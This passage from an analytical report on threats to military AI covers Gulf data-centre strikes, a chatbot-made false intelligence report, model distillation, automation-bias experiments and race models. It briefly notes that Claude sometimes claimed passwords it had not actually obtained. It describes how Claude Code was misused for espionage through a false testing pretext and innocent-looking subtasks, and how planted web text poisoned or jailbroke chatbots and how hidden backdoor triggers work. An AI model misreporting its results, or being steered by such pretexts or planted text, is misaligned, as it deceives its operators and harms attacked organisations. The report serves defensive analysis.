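The claim has some basis. Kahn notes that the US military runs some of its work on AWS, including Claude for certain intelligence functions. But the military doesn't necessarily use all of Amazon's data centers. Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers* cites the Just Security lawyers, who describe a US rule requiring cloud companies to keep government and military data inside the United States or on Pentagon bases. Moving such data to the Gulf would need special permission, and the lawyers knew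 of no such permission. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, also said that sensitive and classified government work stays in facilities in the United States, though he thought the strikes might have affected contractors' data.

When DefenseScoop asked Amazon about military work at the sites, the company pointed to its public status page, and the Pentagon did not immediately respond. The Intercept (2026) and Kahn both report that outsiders do not know whether the strikes interfered with American military computing. These responses reveal little, since a government would not want to tell Iran whether it had hit something important.

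The Georgia Tech article, by a doctoral student in international security, offers other motives. Iran may have wanted to punish the UAE for its ties to Washington, unsettle the world economy, or damage the Gulf's plans to become a centre for AI. It fired thousands of missiles and drones at the UAE and Bahrain, and also hit airports and hotels, so the data centres were a small share of what it struck. Data centres are also large and fragile and have no air defences of their own, so Iran may have hit them simply because they were easy targets.

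Later events make it more plausible that Iran was interested in AI. On 31 March, Iran threatened facilities belonging to 18 American technology companies, which it accused of supplying targeting data for assassinations. The companies included Palantir, which makes Maven. According to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres*, the Revolutionary Guard then claimed to have hit an Oracle centre in Dubai and "destroyed" Amazon's in Bahrain. The outlet could not verify either claim, but Georgia Tech cites a Financial Times report of a drone strike on an Amazon site in Bahrain on 1 April. The threat came a month after the first strikes, so it is better evidence of what Iran wanted by then than of why it attacked on 1 March.

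Other states have attacked data centres. On 11 March a missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit one in Tehran belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah. In 2024 Ukrainian hackers destroyed data in a centre linked to the Russian military. Neither target was reported to have run military AI. Physical attacks can disable a data centre without much precision because its cooling equipment stands in the open. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told the Financial Times that knocking out some of the chillers can take a whole centre offline.

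### The Chinese merchant ship

The clearest public case of AI output nearly causing a military clash involved no known enemy action. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN, describes an intelligence report that circulated in the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. The intelligence report falsely claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

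An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot to assess information about the ship's cargo manifest from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Officials discovered the chatbot's role only when they looked more closely at the intelligence, shortly before the operation was due to begin.

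CNN relied on anonymous sources, and not all of them confirmed every detail. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, four people said the military moved to intercept the ship, two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said aircraft were already in the air. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. Many other outlets ran the story, but they repeated CNN's report without independently confirming it.

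Some details also changed in the retelling. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says the analyst fed the chatbot a mixture of intercepted signals and open sources, while in the Israel National News version the chatbot combined them itself. A rule about what analysts may paste into a chatbot would help prevent the first case, and limits on what the chatbot can search would help prevent the second. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* says the supposed components were bound for Iran, but AFP notes that CNN did not specify where the ship was going or what it carried.

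An opponent could try to cause the same failure on purpose. Shipping documents pass through many companies, and a hostile state could forge a manifest or plant a false cargo record in an open database without touching the chatbot. In this case, the second use of AI also removed a warning sign. A chatbot's rough answer would have looked doubtful, but the report in the standard format looked like a trained analyst's finished work, so officers who received it had no obvious reason to ask how it had been made.

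Officials caught the error in time, which counts in favour of human review, but the military had already begun to act. Officials also had a ship to investigate and a reason to hesitate before boarding it. A false entry in a list of hundreds of targets would receive less attention. One of CNN's sources said that similar AI fabrications had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, and some officials said that analysts were under pressure to produce reports faster because of the rapid adoption of AI.

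### Copying American models and spying with them

The US government says that Chinese firms are copying American AI models. In an April 2026 memo, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to "distill" leading American models, mostly by entities in China. Distilling a model means training a smaller, cheaper one on its answers. AI companies often do this with their own models, but their terms of service forbid rivals from doing it.

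The memo, as the Washington Examiner quotes it, states that the government has evidence but doesn't describe it. Companies have given more detail. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of distillation by DeepSeek. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Those figures are credible because Anthropic can count accounts and queries on its own service, but it can't see directly how the answers were used in training. It also competes with the firms it accuses and has campaigned for tighter limits on selling chips to China.

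The target here was commercial AI and the likely aim was a better product, so the military consequence is indirect. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". If that is right, an attacker could practise prompt injection in private on a good imitation of a commercial model before trying it on the military version. No public report shows that anyone has used a distilled model this way.

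In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, for espionage against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The operators told Claude that they worked for a security firm doing authorised tests, and split the job into small tasks that each looked innocent. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at only a few decision points. The group succeeded in a small number of cases.

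Anthropic could see the group's instructions to Claude, so it was well placed to describe what the AI did. Some outside researchers complained that the company had not published the technical traces they would need to check its account or attribute the attack to the same group. Anthropic also reported that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to verify its results. Even so, the campaign is stronger evidence than the Virginia exercise that AI can do most of the work of a real intrusion.

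### Text planted on the open web

Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous security researcher who was not working for a government, put malicious text in public code collections on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. In 2025 he reported that DeepSeek's R1 model had learned from the text, and that users could exploit this to get around the model's safety rules. Banerjee and Aarne present the case as proof that attacks on the integrity of AI are already happening.

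Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote. Outsiders cannot easily check it because DeepSeek has not released R1's training data. Chatbots can also search the web while answering, so an odd reply may come from a page the chatbot has just found rather than from a change to the model. A tester could tell the two apart by switching off web search and seeing whether the planted behaviour remained, and ideally by also comparing the model with a version trained without the planted text. The laboratory experiments on poisoning made that second comparison, which Pliny could not do.

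A much bigger effort to influence chatbots may come from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that republish propaganda in dozens of languages. Few people read the sites, so researchers suspect they are meant for the software that collects web pages for AI companies and search engines. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication for government contractors, mentions a study in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that described a coordinated attempt to get AI models to repeat Russian disinformation. It also mentions follow-up research by the Atlantic Council, which found that popular chatbots cited the network's sites. CEPA, a think tank on European policy, reports that a Russian disinformation network published more than six million articles in a year. CEPA's explanation for the volume is that models treat how often a claim appears as a sign that it is true.

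Researchers disagree about how well this works. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots in early 2025 and found that they repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues, writing in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* later that year, found that four popular chatbots repeated such claims in only 5 percent of answers and referred to the network's sites in 8 percent. The references appeared mostly on subjects that reliable news outlets had hardly covered. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that gaps in the available information explained the results better than successful manipulation.

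The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. NewsGuard asked about false stories it knew the network had spread, and worded some questions to invite a false answer, so it measured how chatbots behave under unfavourable conditions. It also sells its data to AI companies, which gives it a commercial interest in the problem. But an attacker can choose unfavourable conditions too. A false report about a little-known port or militia would fill the kind of gap Alyukov and colleagues describe, and military analysts ask about such subjects more often than the public does.

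Neither study shows that the network changed what any model had learned. When a chatbot cites a Pravda page, it has usually found the page through a search. This is easier to fix than a poisoned model because the operator can block the sites at once without retraining. The answer would still mislead a staff officer who used it before the operator blocked the sites.

### Has a state corrupted a fielded military model?

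None of these cases confirms that a state has poisoned or backdoored a military model in use. The military cases involve deception, physical damage or error. The cases of tampering with what a model learned or read all involve civilian chatbots.

| Case | Was AI the intended target? | Confirmed effect on military AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tyres on Russian bombers | Possibly | None |
| Jamming in Ukraine | No, radio links | Faster move to onboard recognition |
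| Strikes on Gulf data centres | Iran claims a military purpose for one site | Unknown |
| Chinese merchant ship | No known attacker | A false report, caused by error |
| Distillation of American models | Yes, commercial models | None |
| Espionage with Claude | No, it was the tool | None |
| Text planted for DeepSeek | Yes, a commercial model | None |
| Pravda network | Probably | None |

Banerjee and Aarne's choice of examples supports the same conclusion. They wrote to persuade the US government that sabotage and backdoors threaten national security, so a confirmed attack by a state on a military model would have been their best example. They used Pliny as their real-world case instead. Their examples of sabotage by states are Stuxnet and Triton, malware that targeted industrial control systems rather than AI.

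The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that no state has attempted such an attack. The attacker has reasons to keep quiet, and so does the victim, who would reveal what had worked by announcing it. The victim's engineers may also have mistaken an attack for an ordinary fault. The Lieber Institute's *Poisoned Wells Before The War* argues that data poisoning matters most before hostilities begin, when there may be no visible failure to report for years.

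A short calculation shows how little the silence reveals. Let *p* be the probability, before looking at the public record, that some state has corrupted a fielded military model, and *d* the probability that such an attack would have become public by now. If there are no false reports, the probability after finding no public case is:

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose *p*, the probability of an attack before considering the lack of public reports, is 20 percent. If only one attack in ten becomes public, the lack of reports lowers the estimate to 18.4 percent. If eight in ten become public, it lowers the estimate to 4.8 percent. These inputs are illustrative, but they show how much the estimate depends on *d*, the chance that an attack becomes public. Stuxnet came to light although it was designed to hide, and the merchant-ship story reached CNN within months. But in both cases something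 had gone visibly wrong, with broken centrifuges in one and a military operation under way in the other. A backdoor that is still waiting for its trigger produces nothing for a source to leak, so its chance of discovery is probably much lower.

Whatever the value of *d*, the formula never gives a result higher than *p*, so a lack of public reports is not evidence that attackers are hiding successfully. An official who believes such attacks are common needs other evidence, such as a captured tool, a defector or a model found to contain a trigger. Governments may hold such evidence in secret, in which case their estimates could reasonably be higher or lower than the public's.

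Publicly reported cases also make bombing and jamming look more common, compared with tampering, than they are. Amazon's customers noticed the strikes in the Gulf within hours because their banking apps stopped working, and Amazon had to explain the outage on a public status page. Iran also had good reason to announce the strikes. Someone who altered a few thousand labels in a classified image collection would not disrupt any customer's service and would have no reason to publicize the attack.

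## Expert workshops and experiments with people

Public cases are a poor guide to how often opponents will attack military AI, so researchers have also asked experts what they expect and tested how people react when a machine gives them wrong advice. These workshops and experiments show what a small group of informed people believe and how people tend to behave in a particular task, but they cannot measure how often a real attack would succeed.

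### What NATO's invited experts expected

NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist funded a study by the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, of how adversaries might counter NATO's AI. Kunertova, who wrote the report, started with public documents and background interviews. Policy experts and scholars then tested her assumptions in a closed workshop, under a rule that let them repeat what they heard but not reveal who had said it. Finally, she wrote scenarios of how military AI might develop over the next decade.

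The interviewees and participants judged four actions most likely:

- blinding the sensors on surveillance aircraft and other platforms, so that no new data comes in
- spreading misinformation that fits no pattern the algorithms have learned
- damaging undersea cables to stop allies from sharing data
- spying on suppliers in their private laboratories

None of these actions alters a model, although files stolen from a laboratory would help someone alter one later. The list resembles what Russia, Ukraine and Iran have reportedly done, perhaps because the participants judged well or perhaps only because they had read news reports of those actions. The workshop was also unclassified, so a participant who knew of a secret case of data poisoning could not have mentioned it.

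Kunertova reports that people seem to be the most vulnerable part of military AI, followed by data and algorithms, with computing power the least vulnerable. People fall for phishing messages tailored to them and lose skills they hand over to machines. Kunertova does not give the number of participants or any vote counts, so the ranking could have been nearly unanimous or very close.

It is surprising that computing power ranked low for vulnerability, because Kunertova counts undersea cables as part of it and the experts expected adversaries to damage those cables. The two judgements are consistent if "vulnerable" means easy to compromise unnoticed, since a cut cable is obvious. If it means easy to disable, the ranking looks doubtful, because Iranian drones had disabled Amazon data centres in the Gulf four weeks before the report appeared.

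The workshop also considered an imagined attack on the Baltic region by large numbers of fast, lethal, AI-enabled drones. Participants ranked seven possible responses by how likely each was to escalate the conflict:

| Response | How participants saw it |
|---|---|
| Diplomacy, electronic warfare | First choices, often used together |
| Conventional strikes, cyberattacks, lasers and microwave weapons | Second choices |
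| Economic sanctions | Useful in the medium term, not immediately |
| Nuclear weapon designed for its electromagnetic pulse, which damages electronics | Least likely, most escalatory, unacceptable over NATO territory |

Kunertova describes the order as a ranking of both escalation and preference, but the two are different. Sanctions, for example, may be a poor immediate response without being especially dangerous. The exercise does show that these experts would rather jam an opponent's AI than bomb it. But Kunertova notes that jamming works only against drones that communicate with one another, so the preferred military response would fail against drones that operate alone.

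Kunertova's scenarios differ in whether AI gives armed forces a real advantage and whether it makes their rivals feel more threatened. In "guarded opportunism", which she considers most plausible, AI brings an advantage without increasing the sense of threat. In "brave new world", it does both, and some states come to see nuclear electromagnetic weapons as a legitimate response to AI. In "minority report", AI brings no decisive advantage, but leaders believe the hype and push autonomous prototypes forward before safety evaluations are complete. A race could therefore weaken security even if AI brought no decisive advantage. A fourth scenario, in which AI brings no advantage and doesn't increase the sense of threat, serves as a baseline. The scenarios are planning aids, and she assigns them no numerical probabilities.

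### Whether AI brings a new kind of weakness

Kunertova argues that military AI does not create new kinds of vulnerability compared with existing cyber risks, but that an attack can do more damage once commanders depend on AI to understand a battle and act in time. The argument fits most of the actions the experts expected, because armies were cutting cables, blinding sensors and spying on suppliers long before they had AI.

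It fits learned backdoors less well. Kunertova mentions poisoned data with hidden triggers but treats it as one more form of cyber operation. Saboteurs have long pursued the same aim in ordinary software, by hiding code that runs only on a certain date or command. An engineer who suspects such code can read the program, find the lines and delete them. A learned backdoor has no such lines, because training spreads it across parameters that nobody can read as instructions. Høyheim and colleagues did remove one, but from a tiny network and using data that contained the trigger.

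A conventional intruder has to get code onto the victim's machine, whereas someone poisoning a language model may need only to publish text on the open web. Better passwords and prompt software updates would not stop this. In the "guarded opportunism" scenario, NATO manages its risks with "disciplined cyber hygiene" and a resilient power supply. These would not be enough against a backdoor. Kunertova goes further in her own recommendations, where she wants NATO to vet the data that goes into decision-support systems and to separate periods of training from periods of use, so that it can isolate poisoned data.

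Her claim is therefore right about what attackers want, but it could mislead an official into thinking that an ordinary cybersecurity team already has the tools to find and repair the damage.

### Trusting the machine too readily

Kunertova lists cognitive bias among human weaknesses. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its reliability justifies. Algorithm aversion is the opposite, a tendency to reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to follow it.

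People can die when operators trust an automated system too much or too little. In 2003, errors in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot air-defence missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people, and the operators' habit of relying on the automatic settings made the problem worse. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

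*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's by the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten test rounds. In most rounds they gave an answer, received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst, and could then change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The survey described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing.

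People with a middling background in AI, a combined measure of knowledge, familiarity and experience, relied on the AI most. They had a 25 percent chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 20 percent for those with the least background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people who know a little about AI think they understand it but don't yet recognise its limits.

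This curve measures how often people changed their answers, whether or not the advice was right. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing. Deferring to a machine isn't obviously a mistake for someone who is guessing. The study is better evidence about who defers to AI than about how much harm deferring does.

### Cadets and serving personnel

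Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. To measure mistakes, they used the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

| | Young public | West Point cadets |
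|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, as a share of all AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

Kahn and colleagues emphasise the fall from 9.0 to 3.9 percent, but those figures include rounds in which the AI was right. The estimates of 18.2 and 8.3 percent are more relevant to a compromised system because they cover only rounds in which the AI was wrong. They also adjust for differences in age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

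The last row is probably a poor measure of algorithm aversion. The cadets had five easier rounds each and received AI advice in 44 percent of rounds, or about 519 cases. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet, who had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

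Military training may explain why the cadets did better, but the experiment can't establish this. West Point selects its students, and the public took the survey in 2022, before chatbots became widespread. Cadets also have less experience than the officers who approve strikes.

Research on serving personnel is still scarce. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The survey used a conjoint experiment, in which people judge imaginary systems that differ in several features at once. It found that officers' trust in an AI system depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations, but it does not show whether they would notice the system's errors.

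The largest of these military experiments is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of an AI targeting system. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI, especially if many civilians might be harmed. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026), an essay by one of the researchers, says the team found no evidence of automation bias. Giving participants more detailed information removed the gap between AI and human sources.

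This is good evidence that soldiers will not approve whatever the machine suggests. It is weaker evidence that they would catch a corrupted target, because the reported results measure willingness to approve strikes, not skill at telling true targets from false ones. A suspicious reviewer may reject both kinds of target. Giving reviewers more detail could even help an attacker who has forged the sources.

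People may also be more careful in an experiment than in a war. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quotes the Israeli paper as citing reports that operators in Gaza approved some suggestions from Lavender, an AI targeting system, in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of such hasty approvals were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence level its commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the commanders decided to accept more errors, and better judgement by individual reviewers would not have changed that decision.

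### Checking a compromised system

The aircraft experiments probably make human review look safer than it would be against a compromised system, because participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the machine's advice. A Maven user forms an opinion with the machine's answer already on the screen.

The machine in the experiments was also wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A backdoored detector would be accurate until its trigger appeared, so its users would have good reason to trust it for months. Official testing might add to that trust, which would be sensible unless the testers had missed a backdoor. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when the survey described the adviser, human or AI, as extensively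 tested, and in 4.6 percent when the survey described it as still in testing.

Time pressure probably makes people worse at checking AI advice, though the military evidence is limited. In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, people switched their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often. But those rounds had both a time limit of seven seconds instead of ten and more heavily obscured aircraft, so either could have caused the increase. Switching after human advice rose by a similar amount.

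*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) gives more direct evidence from an experiment with pathologists. Time pressure made them rely more on the AI and seemed to worsen the harm from wrong advice. However, their reluctance to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether the AI was right or wrong, was a bigger problem than automation bias.

That stubbornness could be useful against an attacker. If analysts had to record their own judgement before seeing the machine's, a false label would mislead them only if it changed their minds. This would take longer, because they would have to study every image from scratch, which is the work the software was supposed to save.

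Even careful reviewers may not be enough if the attacker needs only one false target to get through. Suppose the attacker inserts ten, and reviewers accept each one independently at the rates estimated for wrong advice. The chance that at least one gets through is then 58 percent at the cadets' rate of 8.3 percent, and 87 percent at the public's rate of 18.2 percent. Real rates could be much higher or lower, partly because a convincing decoy is harder to spot than a wrong label on a clearly visible aircraft. A second reviewer would help more with wrong labels than with decoys, which may fool both people.

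Kahn and colleagues tested only errors of commission, in which someone acts on wrong advice. They could not test errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. A launcher missing from the target list leads to an error of omission, and reviewing the listed targets more slowly would not help.

Some outputs are also harder to check than others. In *Fighting with Data*, a study published by the US Army War College, Pfaff (2026) points out that an operator can check a model's identification of a tank against sensor data, but nobody can know in advance whether a plan of attack will work, so people judge it largely by how well it matches their experience. An opponent who corrupted a planning model would therefore want it to produce bad plans that look familiar.

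Kunertova recommends exercises with ambiguous data, degraded sensors and manipulated inputs, so that troops learn to question AI without losing speed. If the organisers recorded how many planted errors each team caught and how long the checks took, armed forces would learn how much protection human review provides at the pace at which they expect to fight.

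## Models of a race between security and speed

How fast armed forces field a system depends partly on how fast they think their rivals are moving. Researchers can study this with game theory, the mathematics of choices in which each side's best move depends on what the other does. A model shows what would happen if states had certain goals and pursued them sensibly, but real states may not behave that way, and the assumptions may not fit military AI.

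Most of the models are solved by finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium can leave every player worse off than another outcome they could have reached together.

### Skimping on safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that later researchers have extended. In it, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

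A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, because a working AI gives the winner 1 and everyone else 1 − *e*. The price is an extra ε/*n* risk of disaster, since a team's carelessness matters only if it wins. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the price, *se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives:

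s = μ / (en)

If the formula gives more than 1, teams choose complete safety. More rivals and more enmity both reduce safety. A larger μ increases it, because skill then matters more than skimping on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know every team's. The table uses their formulas with μ = 1.5.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If every team knows all of them |
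|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

In this model, the race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader who can see a rival close behind. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. But when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, adding teams can make the race safer, because the winner is more likely to be highly capable and highly capable teams can be careful and still win.

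The model fits military AI only loosely. In the model, one winner takes a single prize and a disaster harms everyone equally, whereas a better vehicle detector gives an army a temporary advantage and, if it fails, mostly harms that army and people nearby. The AI in the model also fails without an opponent trying to corrupt it.

### Luck and secrecy

The team with the highest score always wins in *Racing to the Precipice*. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. Two states compete, and each one's performance, *k*, is again its capability minus its safety. The chance that state *i* beats state *j* is:

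e^(m·kᵢ) / [e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ)]

Here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *m* is "decisiveness", or how much a small lead in performance counts. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time when *m* is 1, 73 percent when *m* is 5 and 98 percent when *m* is 20.

States have little reason to cut corners when luck mostly determines the result, so less decisive races are usually safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues infer that states should be most careful early in a race, when nobody knows which approach will work. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union were still publishing important results on fission.

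*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a similar formula for two countries that can race or pause. If they start even and only one races, that country's chance of winning rises from 50 to 82 percent when uncertainty is low (0.1 on the model's scale), but only to 54 percent when uncertainty is high (1.0). Even a country that cares only about itself may not find a gain of four percentage points worth the loss of safety.

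Allowing for luck also changes the finding about information. States compete less if they discover they are far apart, but cut safety to get ahead if they discover they are close. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, where enmity is 0.9, openness is more dangerous than secrecy only when *m* is above about 6.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the race to build intercontinental missiles. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. But the American total passed 1,000 by 1965, so most of the build-up came after the United States knew how few missiles the Soviets had, and secrecy can't explain that part. Emery-Xu and colleagues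 also chose their historical cases to illustrate the model, which is a much weaker test than applying it to cases chosen in advance.

One extension of the model lets the loser cause harm as well, which is closer to military AI, where both states field their systems and either side's can fail. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so it is less cautious. When neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, enmity is 0.9, and both contribute equally to the risk, each chooses 55 percent of the safety it would have chosen if only the winner's safety mattered.

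### Waiting, catching up and falling behind

Neither model includes time, which security requires. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that each decide, in every period, whether to use a new technology now or wait until they understand it better. A state that doesn't wait can use the most capable version it knows how to build, or a weaker version it understands well enough to use more safely. Knowledge has three levels, and a state that reaches the top level can no longer cause a disaster.

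In this model, making a technology safer can make disaster more likely. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If the most capable version has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster each time a state uses it, both states always use it. If the chance is above about 20 percent, both can do better by waiting, and they settle for the weaker version if the state that is behind catches up. Reducing the risk from 21 to 16 percent may therefore lead both states to use a version they had avoided. Economists call this risk compensation. Once both states are using the most capable version, every further improvement in safety lowers the chance of disaster.

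*Safety Not Guaranteed* also questions whether a close race is always the most dangerous. A state that is hopelessly behind gives up. A state that is behind but has a usable system may gamble on it if it badly wants to avoid losing. Once it has caught up, it becomes more careful because it can get the same performance at less risk.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a laboratory study of people playing a race game, also found that falling behind led players towards unsafe development. The players stood in for companies, so the result suggests how people who feel they are losing may behave, but it is weaker evidence about a defence ministry with lawyers, budgets and several layers of approval.

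In most of these models, a disaster harms both sides, so each has a reason to fear the other's carelessness. But a compromised targeting system mainly harms its owner. Stafford and colleagues also modeled this case and still found a race to the bottom, because each state wants to avoid losing. The United States accepted losses of its own during the Second World War, as its military hurried from biplanes to jets. Stafford and colleagues cite a figure from former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig that aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people in that period.

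### Racing against thieves and saboteurs

The outcome of a race can also depend on what rivals do to each other's technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues left espionage out of their model, though they note that Soviet spying probably brought the Soviet atomic bomb forward by a year or two.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that theft undermines the case for racing to superintelligence. If China can steal the finished model's parameters, the United States gains no lasting lead by hurrying. The same reasoning applies to less capable systems. Suppose a state could field a new model today and its rival would need 12 months to develop an equivalent. If the state fields the model at once and the rival steals it after three months, the lead lasts three months. If the state first spends six months on security that prevents the theft, the lead lasts six months. Delay therefore gives the longer lead,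 provided the rival could use the stolen model immediately. This assumption favours the case for security, since the rival would also need suitable sensors, data links and trained staff.

Theft could also speed up a race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast in which a foreign power obtains an American model. The leak sets off a sprint to copy the system and scale it up, and any safety margin disappears. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that a rival could erase much of a lead without taking the model itself, but that AI might help developers improve their security enough to stop such attacks reliably.

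Nobody knows yet how much importance to give the theft of AI models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that, as of December 2025, no theft of a model's parameters had been publicly confirmed, although attackers had breached leading AI companies in other ways.

Recent models of deliberate attack mostly concern one attacker and one defender, except for models of the sabotage threats behind mutual assured AI malfunction. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), the defender first commits to a level of testing and repair. The attacker sees this and decides how hard to search for a flaw. If the defender is likely to find the flaw first, the attacker may decide the search isn't worth the effort.

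An invented example shows how this could work. An attacker would take 12 months on average to find a certain flaw and the defender would take six, with the exact times random. The attacker finds the flaw first one time in three. If the defender doubles its rate of discovery, this falls to one in five, and if the attacker responds by halving its own effort, to one in nine. Security spending then reduces the risk both directly and by deterring the attacker. But it deters the attacker only if the attacker knows about it, and armed forces usually keep such spending secret.

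*The Adversarial Discount* (2026), a model of AI in cybersecurity, describes the opposite effect. The more AI a defender installs, the more there is for an attacker's AI to wear down, so the attacker gains more from investing in AI too. Neither model settles whether better defences discourage attackers or provoke them. Both suggest that the chance of compromise depends on what each side does, whereas in simpler games it is fixed.

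### An illustrative game

The following game uses invented numbers to isolate the question of whether rivalry pushes states to neglect security when each state bears the harm from its own neglect. Two states each choose whether to field a system early or secure it first. If both secure it first, each gets 5. If only one fields early, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. If both field early, neither has an advantage and each gets 5.

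A state that fields a system early also risks having it compromised. The expected loss is *q* × *L*, where *q* is the chance of compromise and *L* is the damage. The table gives one state's result, and the other's is symmetric.

| | Rival secures first | Rival fields early |
|---|---|---|
| Secure first | 5 | 2 |
| Field early | 8 − qL | 5 − qL |

If *L* is 10 and *q* is 0.2, the expected loss is 2. Fielding early then yields 6 instead of 5 against a rival that secures first, and 3 instead of 2 against a rival that fields early, so it is the better choice whatever the rival does. Both states therefore field early and get 3 each, although each would get 5 if both secured first. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the situation that Xu and Yang described in PLA Daily.

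With *q* at 0.4, the expected loss is 4. A state that fields early then gets 4 instead of 5 if the other state secures first, and 1 instead of 2 if the other fields early. Both states therefore secure first and get 5, although their hostility and the advantage of moving first have not changed. Before the expected loss is subtracted, fielding early gains a state 3 points, so the better choice changes from fielding early to securing first when *q* reaches 0.3.

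Suppose both states believe *q* is 0.2 when it is really 0.4. Both field early and get 1 each. If only one state makes this mistake, it gets 4 instead of 5, while the other gets 2 instead of 5. The other state loses three times as much as the mistaken one, so in this game it would benefit from correcting its rival's estimate.

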